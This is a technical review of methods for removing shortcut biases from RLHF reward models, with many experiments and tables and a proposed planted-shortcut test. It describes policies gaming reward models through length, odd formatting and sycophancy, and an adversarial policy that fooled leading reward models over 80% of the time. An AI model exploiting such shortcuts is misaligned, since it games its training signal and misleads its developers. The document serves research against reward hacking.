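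Both choices take computing time. If each round adds 1,000 pairs, the fourth reward model trains on 4,000 pairs, and one pass through the data for all four models covers 10,000. Restarting the policy requires a full training run every round, and a full run took 6,000 steps in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. The weak learner takes little computing time, but it should only score pairs it has not trained on. Developers could split the new pairs in half, train one weak learner on each half, and use it to score the other. Each weak learner would then train on 500 pairs, a quarter of the number Utama and colleagues used for MNLI.

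Human annotation is likely to be the main expense. Wolf and colleagues avoided it by using a simulated annotator whose labels were correct by definition, so their results show what the loop can do with perfect labels.

### Why the loop needs fresh labels

Unlabelled responses full of tripled spaces contain no information about whether people like tripled spaces. If the current reward model labelled the new pairs, it would mark the responses it already scores too highly as preferred, and retraining would reinforce the error.

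Even with fresh labels, a round may contain little evidence about the feature that matters. In the earlier example, optimisation raised the share of responses with a feature from 0.1% to 96%. If both responses in a pair come from the optimised policy, only about 77 pairs in 1,000 differ in the feature. Pairing each new response with one from the starting model would raise this to about 960, but any other feature that differs between the two models could then predict the label too.

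Fresh labels are easy to get when a program can check the answers. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updated a reward model at every step of policy training on maths problems. A rule-based checker picked a correct response from the policy's own samples, and a language model rewrote it to reach a wrong answer. The checker missed many correct answers, but 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, so it was a reliable source of positive examples. The method raised average accuracy by 0.54% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Because the wrong answers were rewrites of correct ones, a wrong answer from the policy that fooled the reward model would not itself enter the training data.

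### What an updated weak learner would remove

Adding a weak learner to the loop can undo some of the benefit of fresh labels. Suppose a feature occurs only in the new pairs, and the weak learner has learned it and is calibrated. The table shows the main model's best score difference, logit p − logit b, for two responses that differ only in this feature. A positive difference means the response with the feature scores higher.

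| Annotators' attitude to the feature | How often they choose the response with it | Ordinary retraining | Retraining against the weak learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dislike it | 10% | −2.20 | 0.00 |
| Share the bias towards it | 75% | 1.10 | 0.00 |

If annotators are indifferent to the feature, ordinary retraining already removes the bonus and the weak learner adds nothing. If they dislike it, the weak learner does harm, because "tripled spaces are bad" is a simple rule that predicts the new labels well. The weak learner learns this rule, which leaves the main model with no training signal for it. If the weak learner is overconfident and predicts 2% instead of 10%, the main model even ends up with a bonus of 1.69 for tripled spaces.

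The updated weak learner helps only if annotators also rely on the shortcut. Ordinary retraining would then reinforce the bias, since every round adds labels that favor it. But the labels would look the same if annotators had a good reason for their preference, and the weak learner would remove that preference too.

Developers could instead reuse a weak learner from an earlier round, which was not trained on data with the feature and would ideally give b = 0.5. The main model would then learn the full penalty when annotators dislike the feature, but it would also learn the full bias when annotators share that bias.

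*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026)) targets biased annotators directly.

The paper's experiments mix correct labels with labels from simulated biased annotators, and its loss gives a pair less weight the more biased the chosen response appears. The weighting requires a score for the bias, so someone has to identify the bias first.

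### Comparing the two scores without new labels

A cheaper variant would collect no labels during policy training. Developers would score each policy response with both the weak learner and the main reward model, standardise the scores against those of the starting policy's responses, and send unusual cases to human reviewers. Each unusual combination of the two scores has at least two possible explanations.

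| Change during policy training | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores rise | Responses improve in ways that even the weak learner detects | The policy exploits a shortcut that both models reward |
| Main score rises, weak score stays level | Responses improve in ways too complex for the weak learner | The policy exploits a shortcut that the weak learner missed |
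| Main score rises, weak score falls | The policy drops padding that the weak learner rewarded | The main model is over-corrected and rewards the opposite of the shortcut |

Reviewers can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right, so this variant can only help them decide where to look. Training with a product of experts also produces some divergence by design. The main model's ideal score is the ordinary reward minus the weak learner's score, so the main score rises when the weak score falls and the ordinary reward stays the same.

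No published test of this variant with a weak learner appears to exist either. The closest experiment, in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), used two full-strength reward models and trained a policy to write responses that one scores highly and the other scores poorly. In a simulation where a 70-billion-parameter reward model defined true quality, the correlation between the two models' disagreement and quality was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among the adversarial ones, where disagreement was much larger. Small disagreements are therefore weak evidence about quality, but a very large one suggests a bad response.

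The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading public reward models, one of which had 340 billion parameters. The models gave high scores to responses without punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle. Without using annotators, Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an adversarial response as the rejected one. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and policy training could run for three times as many steps without signs of over-optimisation.

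A weak learner would probably be a poor substitute for the second reward model. It cannot detect complex kinds of quality, so its scores would also differ from the main model's on many excellent responses. Automatically labelling those responses as rejected would train the main model to penalise quality.

### Online and frozen rewards

Updating a reward during policy training can stop a policy from exploiting length. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) learned a reward from demonstrations instead of preferences, using 4,000 demonstrations written by GPT-5.1. They described each response by eight features, including length, topic and an AI judge's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's responses, and the policy received a higher reward for responses that the classifier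 rated as more like demonstrations.

Wiliński and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy that had already learned to imitate the demonstrations. When they froze the classifier, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier eventually rated the policy's responses as more like demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves. When they kept refitting the classifier to recent responses, the average length stayed near 648 tokens. The resulting policy beat the original model in 85.8% of decided comparisons, compared with 58.1% for the policy trained with the frozen classifier.

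The benefit of refitting came almost entirely from controlling length. After length was removed from the features, the policy won 84.6% of comparisons with refitting and 83.7% without it. Someone who already knew about the length shortcut could therefore have got nearly the same result by deleting that feature.

Refitting the classifier needed no annotators because its labels only record whether a response is a demonstration or came from the policy. Labels for a preference reward model can't be produced this way. The classifier also treats any difference from the demonstrations as a fault, even if the policy's response is better, and it cannot detect a shortcut outside its eight features.

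*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* comes closest to updating a weak model in preference learning. It repeatedly retrains a small length model, and the reward model's loss penalises any correlation, positive or negative, between its scores and the length model's predictions. Retraining lets the length model track changes in the reward model, but only for length, a bias specified in advance.

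### Searching for the reward model's own failures

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) presents REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to generate responses it scores wrongly. A language model trained to write preferred responses proposes likely next tokens, and REFORM picks those that lower the reward. A second language model, trained on reversed preferences, proposes tokens for bad responses, and REFORM picks those that raise the reward. If a good response generated this way scores below the original rejected response, or a bad one scores above the original chosen response, REFORM adds the corrected pair to the training data.

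REFORM starts its search from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work found that such pairs strongly influence the reward model. Weak-learner debiasing gives these easy pairs the least weight, but REFORM keeps them and adds counterexamples built from them.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained reward models on responses with added padding, repetition, misspellings or capital letters. They report that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average, though it got slightly worse for capital letters. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ordinary pairs from HH-RLHF fell from 63.3% to 62.7%, a difference of three pairs out of 512. On a second dataset, it fell from 68.8% to 67.0%.

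The new responses are variants that take their labels from the language model that wrote them, not from a person. Two AI judges checked how often these labels were right. The labels are a weak point because a variant steered towards a low reward may score low by being a worse response.

*RewardExplainer* produces both training data and descriptions of shortcuts. An explainer, which is a language model, compares two responses and proposes reasons why the reward model scored one higher. Other models test each reason by adding the feature it names to the lower-scoring response and removing that feature from the higher-scoring one. The reason passes if the reward changes as predicted both times. Training on these outcomes raised one explainer's pass rate from 32% to 48%.

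The researchers chose six features that seemed unrelated to quality, had GPT-4o write them into rejected responses, and fine-tuned reward models on the resulting pairs. The table shows accuracy on a reward-hacking benchmark, with a control that used the same amount of general preference data.

| Reward model | Before | General data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
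| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

General data alone produced more than half of each gain. The explainer's training data also included two collections of known reward-hacking patterns, so its discoveries were not entirely independent of earlier work.

### Reweighting with an up-to-date measure

In *DynaCF*, the reweighting method based on surface edits, Liu and colleagues give each pair the weight

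w = max(0.1, 1 − s),

where s is the average change in the score difference when the chosen response is edited, plus a penalty for edits that reverse the preference. If the edits change the difference by 0.4 on average and reverse nothing, the pair keeps 60% of its weight.

When Liu and colleagues measured only once, after a short warm-up, accuracy on RM-Bench was 67.7%, still lower than with ordinary training. Accuracy rose steadily as they updated the weights more often. This indirectly supports updating a weak learner, since a reward model's reliance on shortcuts changes during training. But the edits come from rules fixed in advance, and the experiments use only benchmarks, without training a policy.

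In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues calculate each pair's weight from its susceptibility, which is the pair's estimated effect on benchmark losses. When a weight is negative, they swap the pair's labels, as they did for 5.3% of pairs in the main experiment.

The correction lowered accuracy on requests that sound unsafe but deserve an answer. In cases where the better response was also longer or more formatted, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which annotators had chosen an answer at least twice as long as the refusal they rejected. The method had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy without weakening the debiasing.

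Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours, which would be a lot of compute to repeat every round. However, the weights transfer within a model family. Weights computed for a 9-billion-parameter model raised accuracy on the hardest pairs by 16.0 points for a 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 points for a 27-billion-parameter model in the same family, but by only 2.8 points for a Llama model.

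### Which methods can find an absent shortcut

To find a shortcut that is absent from the original data, a method needs responses that contain the shortcut and a judgement of those responses that does not share the reward model's error. The methods differ in where they get the responses and the judgements.

| Method | Source of new responses | Source of judgement | Can it find an absent shortcut? |
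|---|---|---|---|
| Weak learner, original data | None | Original labels | No |
| Weak learner, updated in the loop | Current policy | Fresh labels | Yes, through the fresh labels |
| Wiliński and colleagues | Current policy | Demonstrations | Only within the eight features |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Policy trained to attack | Second reward model | Yes, unless both models share the error |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Steered language models | Labels inherited from those models | Yes, if those models are likely to write it |
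| *RewardExplainer* | Rewritten responses | AI judgement | Only if the responses it compares contain it |
| *DynaCF* (Liu and colleagues) | Rule-based edits | Original labels | Only if an edit introduces it |
| *Patterning in Practice* (Wang and colleagues) | None | Benchmark | No, though a benchmark may reveal it |

The adversarial policy and REFORM search furthest beyond the original data, and neither uses a weak learner. Both can still miss errors that an ordinary policy would exploit. REFORM considers only tokens to which its language models assign high probability. The adversarial policy searches for responses on which two reward models disagree, so it can miss an error that both share. Sampling from the ordinary policy itself avoids this problem, but someone then has to judge the samples. *RewardExplainer* could reduce that work if developers ran it on pairs of responses from before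 and after policy training, because people would review a short list of proposed features instead of thousands of responses.

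## How to test whether unnamed shortcuts have been removed

Developers can test whether a method has removed a named shortcut by building a challenge set, as McCoy and colleagues did for word overlap with HANS, but they can't build one for a shortcut that nobody has named. NLI researchers therefore took a bias they already knew about, gave the method no information about it during training, and then tested the model on the challenge set for that bias.

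### Tuning without bias labels

This simulation works only if the challenge data are also not used to choose a method's settings. Someone who picks the size of the weak model by its effect on HANS has used knowledge of the word-overlap shortcut. Such a leak can determine the result. *Just Train Twice* lost its whole advantage on bird photographs when its developers tuned it for average accuracy.

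Utama and colleagues avoided the problem by using only training data to choose their weak model. Clark and colleagues tuned on development sets drawn from the same distribution as their out-of-domain test sets, but they limited how much information about the biases this gave them by using the same weight for the small model's loss in every experiment. A single weight that works for text, photographs and questions about images can't contain much information about any one bias. But that weight may not suit preference data, and developers facing an unknown shortcut would have no development set to check it on.

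Two other parts of their work are useful for reward models. They compared their method with one designed using prior knowledge of the bias, which shows roughly how much improvement was possible. They also warn that a challenge set may contain a second bias that its makers overlooked, in which case a model that relies on neither bias gets an unfairly low score.

### RM-Bench and misleading style

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, tests for reliance on length and formatting. In its hard setting, the worse response has the more attractive style, so a model that relies on style chooses wrongly. In the easy setting, the better response has the more attractive style. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) compares its debiased reward model, PRISM, with twelve others. The table shows accuracy for four of the thirteen models.

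| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% |
| PRISM (Llama-3.1-8B) | 90.6% | 76.3% | 46.9% |

When style was misleading, three of these models scored below the 50% that guessing would give. The scores date from 2025, and newer reward models may do better. In 2026, the reweighted model in *Patterning in Practice* beat all thirteen in the hard setting, but its training weights came from the same benchmark. RM-Bench is also a challenge set for two named shortcuts, so a good score is weak evidence about other shortcuts.

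### The audit of five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested for a wider range of biases. Four of their five reward models were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and the fifth was an older DeBERTa model. They also tried to remove the biases with a simple edit. They averaged the model's internal activations over responses with a feature, subtracted the average over responses without it, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, and the edit removes that direction from each activation h:

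h_edited = h − (p · h) p.

| Bias | Finding | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Both wordiness and brevity can beat correctness | Reduced the bias |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure" | Reduced the bias in all five models |
| Answer position (new) | Preferences varied by 2% to 28% with the position of the answer | Clearly reduced the variation in three models |
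| Sycophancy | Models favoured a user's wrong suggestion on 24% to 63% of questions they otherwise got right | No clean fix |
| Model style (new) | Rewards correlated with how typical a response was of a particular language model | Classed as resistant |

Model style was measured by comparing each response's probability under one language model with its probability under a panel of others. The correlation between this measure and reward averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. The edit could not reduce sycophantic agreement with wrong suggestions without drawbacks such as less agreement with correct ones.

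Developers of a weak-learner method could use these tests as hidden challenge sets, provided they did not tune on them. The tests for sycophancy and model style would be the most informative, because a simple correction does not remove those biases. But all five tests cover biases that somebody had already thought of.

### What can happen when developers suppress one bias

Lamparth and colleagues studied what happens to the other biases after a correction. They describe each response by measurable features φ_1 to φ_K, such as length and expressed confidence. On a fixed audit set, they find the weighted sum of these features that best approximates the reward, and call the weights g_1 to g_K. The standard correction for feature i is

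r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − g_i φ_i(x, y).

On the audit set, this makes the weight on feature i exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, so auditing the targeted feature on the same data will always show success.

The taxonomy compares the best policy for r′ with the best policy for r at the same β. The comparison is based on the change in true quality, ΔJ, and the change in the average of each untargeted spurious feature, Δ_j.

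| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A further category, audit-distribution sensitivity, covers corrections whose outcome depends on the audit set, for example on whether people or a language model labelled it. Overcorrection may happen because the correction is too large or because it removes real information about quality. Developers can tell which by subtracting only a fraction of g_i φ_i. If some fraction improves quality, the correction was too large.

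Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty experiment shows substitution in practice. They subtracted λ points of reward for every 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
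| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |

They classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution. Hedging makes answers longer, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers. The loss of accuracy at λ = 8 is large but imprecisely estimated, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52%. The rise in confidence is small, and they did not check whether the reward model relied more on confidence in the trained policy's responses. The penalty may have damaged accuracy directly.

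They also tested Huang and colleagues' length calibration on five reward models, each of which picked the best of 64 responses. Across all prompts together, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04, and by this measure all five corrections would have counted as successes. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the average strength rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Length-controlled win rates against the uncorrected model fell slightly below 50% for two reward models and rose slightly above it for two others. On maths problems, one model's accuracy dropped from 71.5% to 67.9%.

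### Why a fixed test set cannot certify success

The proof that audit scores are not enough uses three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The reward is their sum, true quality is the third feature alone, and the correction removes length from the reward. Four starting policies differ only in how the features correlate across their responses. Removing length changes average confidence by −ρ_LC/β and average quality by −ρ_LQ/β, where ρ_LC and ρ_LQ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality. The table uses β = 1 and sets the small correlation in the third row to 0.1.

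| ρ_LC | ρ_LQ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same audit set, reward model and correction, so every score computed from these is the same. More test questions of the same kind would not help tell the cases apart.

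Under the taxonomy, any change in another spurious feature is redirection, even one most developers would welcome, such as the fall in confidence in the second and third rows. If ρ_LC were set to −0.5, confidence would rise instead, and the proof would still hold.

Comparing policies at the same β also exaggerates some losses. Removing a term weakens the reward, so the policy stays closer to its starting point. If β were lowered until both policies had the same KL divergence from that starting point, the loss in the last row would shrink from 0.5 to 0.09, and the third row would show a gain of 0.35. Quality would still rise in some rows and fall in the last, so the main conclusion holds. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting reward scale before and after a correction, which would reveal part of this problem.

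Audit scores still have some value. In one experiment, researchers trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench predicted how well the resulting policies performed, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. The proof also has an exception. If the audited responses come from the starting policy and β is known, developers can reweight them by e^(r/β) to estimate the optimised policy's averages. This estimate is unreliable when optimisation favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

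Measuring ΔJ and every Δ_j on the optimised policies is enough to identify the outcome. Of the 30 methods in Lamparth and colleagues' survey, five lowered true quality in at least one setting. Another twelve, including Shen and colleagues' product of experts, improved quality on some measure, but there was too little reported data on other biases to rule out substitution. For the remaining thirteen, the evidence did not show whether quality rose or fell.

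### Does this favour removing several biases at once?

A policy can substitute one bias for another only if it has another to exploit, so removing several together should leave fewer substitutes. The same three-feature model shows this effect when ρ_LC is −0.5, ρ_LQ is 0.1, and the policies have the same KL divergence.

| Removed from the reward | Average length | Average confidence | Average quality |
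|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Length | −0.42 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Length and confidence | 0.15 | 0.00 | 1.48 |

Removing only the length bias doubles confidence and slightly lowers quality, while removing both the length and confidence biases raises quality by about a third. This supports the aim of weak-learner debiasing. But a weak learner that captures length and not confidence would lead to the results in the second row, and its developers would not know which row described their model. They would also lack a list of the remaining spurious features, which Lamparth and colleagues' test requires.

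Their results support targeting several biases at once, but they also suggest that accuracy on preference pairs is not proof that a method has done so. Even when a method targets a stated list of biases, testing it can show only that the reward model did not replace one measured feature with another. Removing related features together can also discard information about quality that they share.

### The standard that PRISM and DIR set

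PRISM and DIR, both from 2025, target several named biases at once, and a weak-learner method would have to match their evaluations. PRISM penalises correlations between the reward and features such as length, vocabulary and an AI judge's rating of sycophancy. Ye and colleagues tested it on RewardBench and RM-Bench, and used it to train 9-billion-parameter policies or select their responses. The policies had higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison with GPT-4, with PRISM than with three other reward models.

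On RM-Bench, PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, but its accuracy in the hard setting was 46.9%, only 0.3 points above the Skywork model's. Formatting may explain the small gain, since RM-Bench varies it and PRISM's listed features do not include it. PRISM's overall score is also uncertain. Ye and colleagues report 71.0%, but PRISM's accuracies average 71.3% across the three difficulty levels and 73.1% across the four subject areas, and these averages should agree.

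*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* presents DIR, which trains the reward model so that its internal representation contains as little information as possible about a labelled bias. The paper tests DIR on length, sycophancy and formatting. It evaluates the reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, and the trained policies on maths problems, general knowledge and two benchmarks of open-ended answers. DIR did better than earlier debiasing methods but, as with PRISM, someone has to choose the biases.

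### A test with planted shortcuts

A direct test of weak-learner debiasing would need three separate groups: organisers who plant shortcuts, developers who train reward models without knowing what the shortcuts are, and raters who judge the policies. The organisers could start with 100,000 preference pairs and plant one shortcut of each of the four kinds described earlier.

| Kind | Planted feature | How the organisers plant it |
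|---|---|---|
| Simple and common | The response opens by restating the question | It wins 70% of the 20,000 pairs in which one response has it, whatever the quality |
| Rare | The response contains "as a rule of thumb" | It wins 90% of 200 pairs |
| Complex | British spelling if the prompt contains a number, American spelling if not | The response that follows the rule wins 70% of 20,000 pairs |
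| Absent | The response ends with a row of dashes | It appears in no pair, but the checkpoint from which every reward model starts already favours it |

If half the prompts contain a number, spelling alone does not predict the label, so a model has to combine the prompt with the response. The organisers should check in advance that an ordinary reward model learns the first three shortcuts and keeps the fourth. They should also train the starting policies to produce each feature in about 1% of responses, because a policy cannot exploit a feature it never produces.

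A clean version of the data would contain the same features, but its labels would not depend on them, and it would come with a checkpoint that does not favour dashes. Ordinary training on this version would show the best result developers could hope for, as in Clark and colleagues' comparison with a known bias. Weak-learner training on it would show how much quality the method loses when there is no planted shortcut.

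On each version, the developers would train an 8-billion-parameter reward model alone and with weak learners of 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters. With four random seeds, this makes 32 reward models. Before seeing any policy results, the developers would choose one weak learner using only the training data. Training policies against every reward model, from two starting models and at three KL budgets, such as 3, 10 and 30, makes 192 policies. A KL divergence of 3 is about as much optimisation as picking the best of 64 responses. The developers would fix the KL divergence instead of β because, at a fixed β, smaller reward differences would change the policy less, which could be mistaken for debiasing.

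Programs can count the planted features in the policies' responses. The organisers should also measure length, formatting, stated confidence and agreement with users' mistakes, to detect whether the policies have switched from the planted features to other shortcuts. Raters who did not label the training data would compare responses without knowing which method produced them. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 1.6 percentage points.

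| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| The simple shortcut becomes almost as rare as with clean data, raters prefer the debiased policies, and no other measured bias grows | The method transfers, at least for simple and common shortcuts |
| The rare and complex shortcuts also become much less common, with no loss of quality | The method transfers to a wider range of unnamed shortcuts |
| The simple shortcut shrinks, but another bias grows and raters see no improvement | The method moves the problem instead of solving it |
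| Raters prefer ordinary policies when both methods use clean data | The weak learner removes too much quality |
| Only weak learners that the developers did not choose give good results | The method works only for people who already know the shortcut |

The absent shortcut, rows of dashes, is a check on the experiment. Reweighting provides no information about it, so if rows of dashes became less common under debiasing, the organisers should look for a side effect of training before crediting the weak learner. The verdict also depends on the KL budget. If the debiased policies win at a KL divergence of 3 and lose at 30, the method would suit best-of-64 selection but not long reinforcement learning runs.
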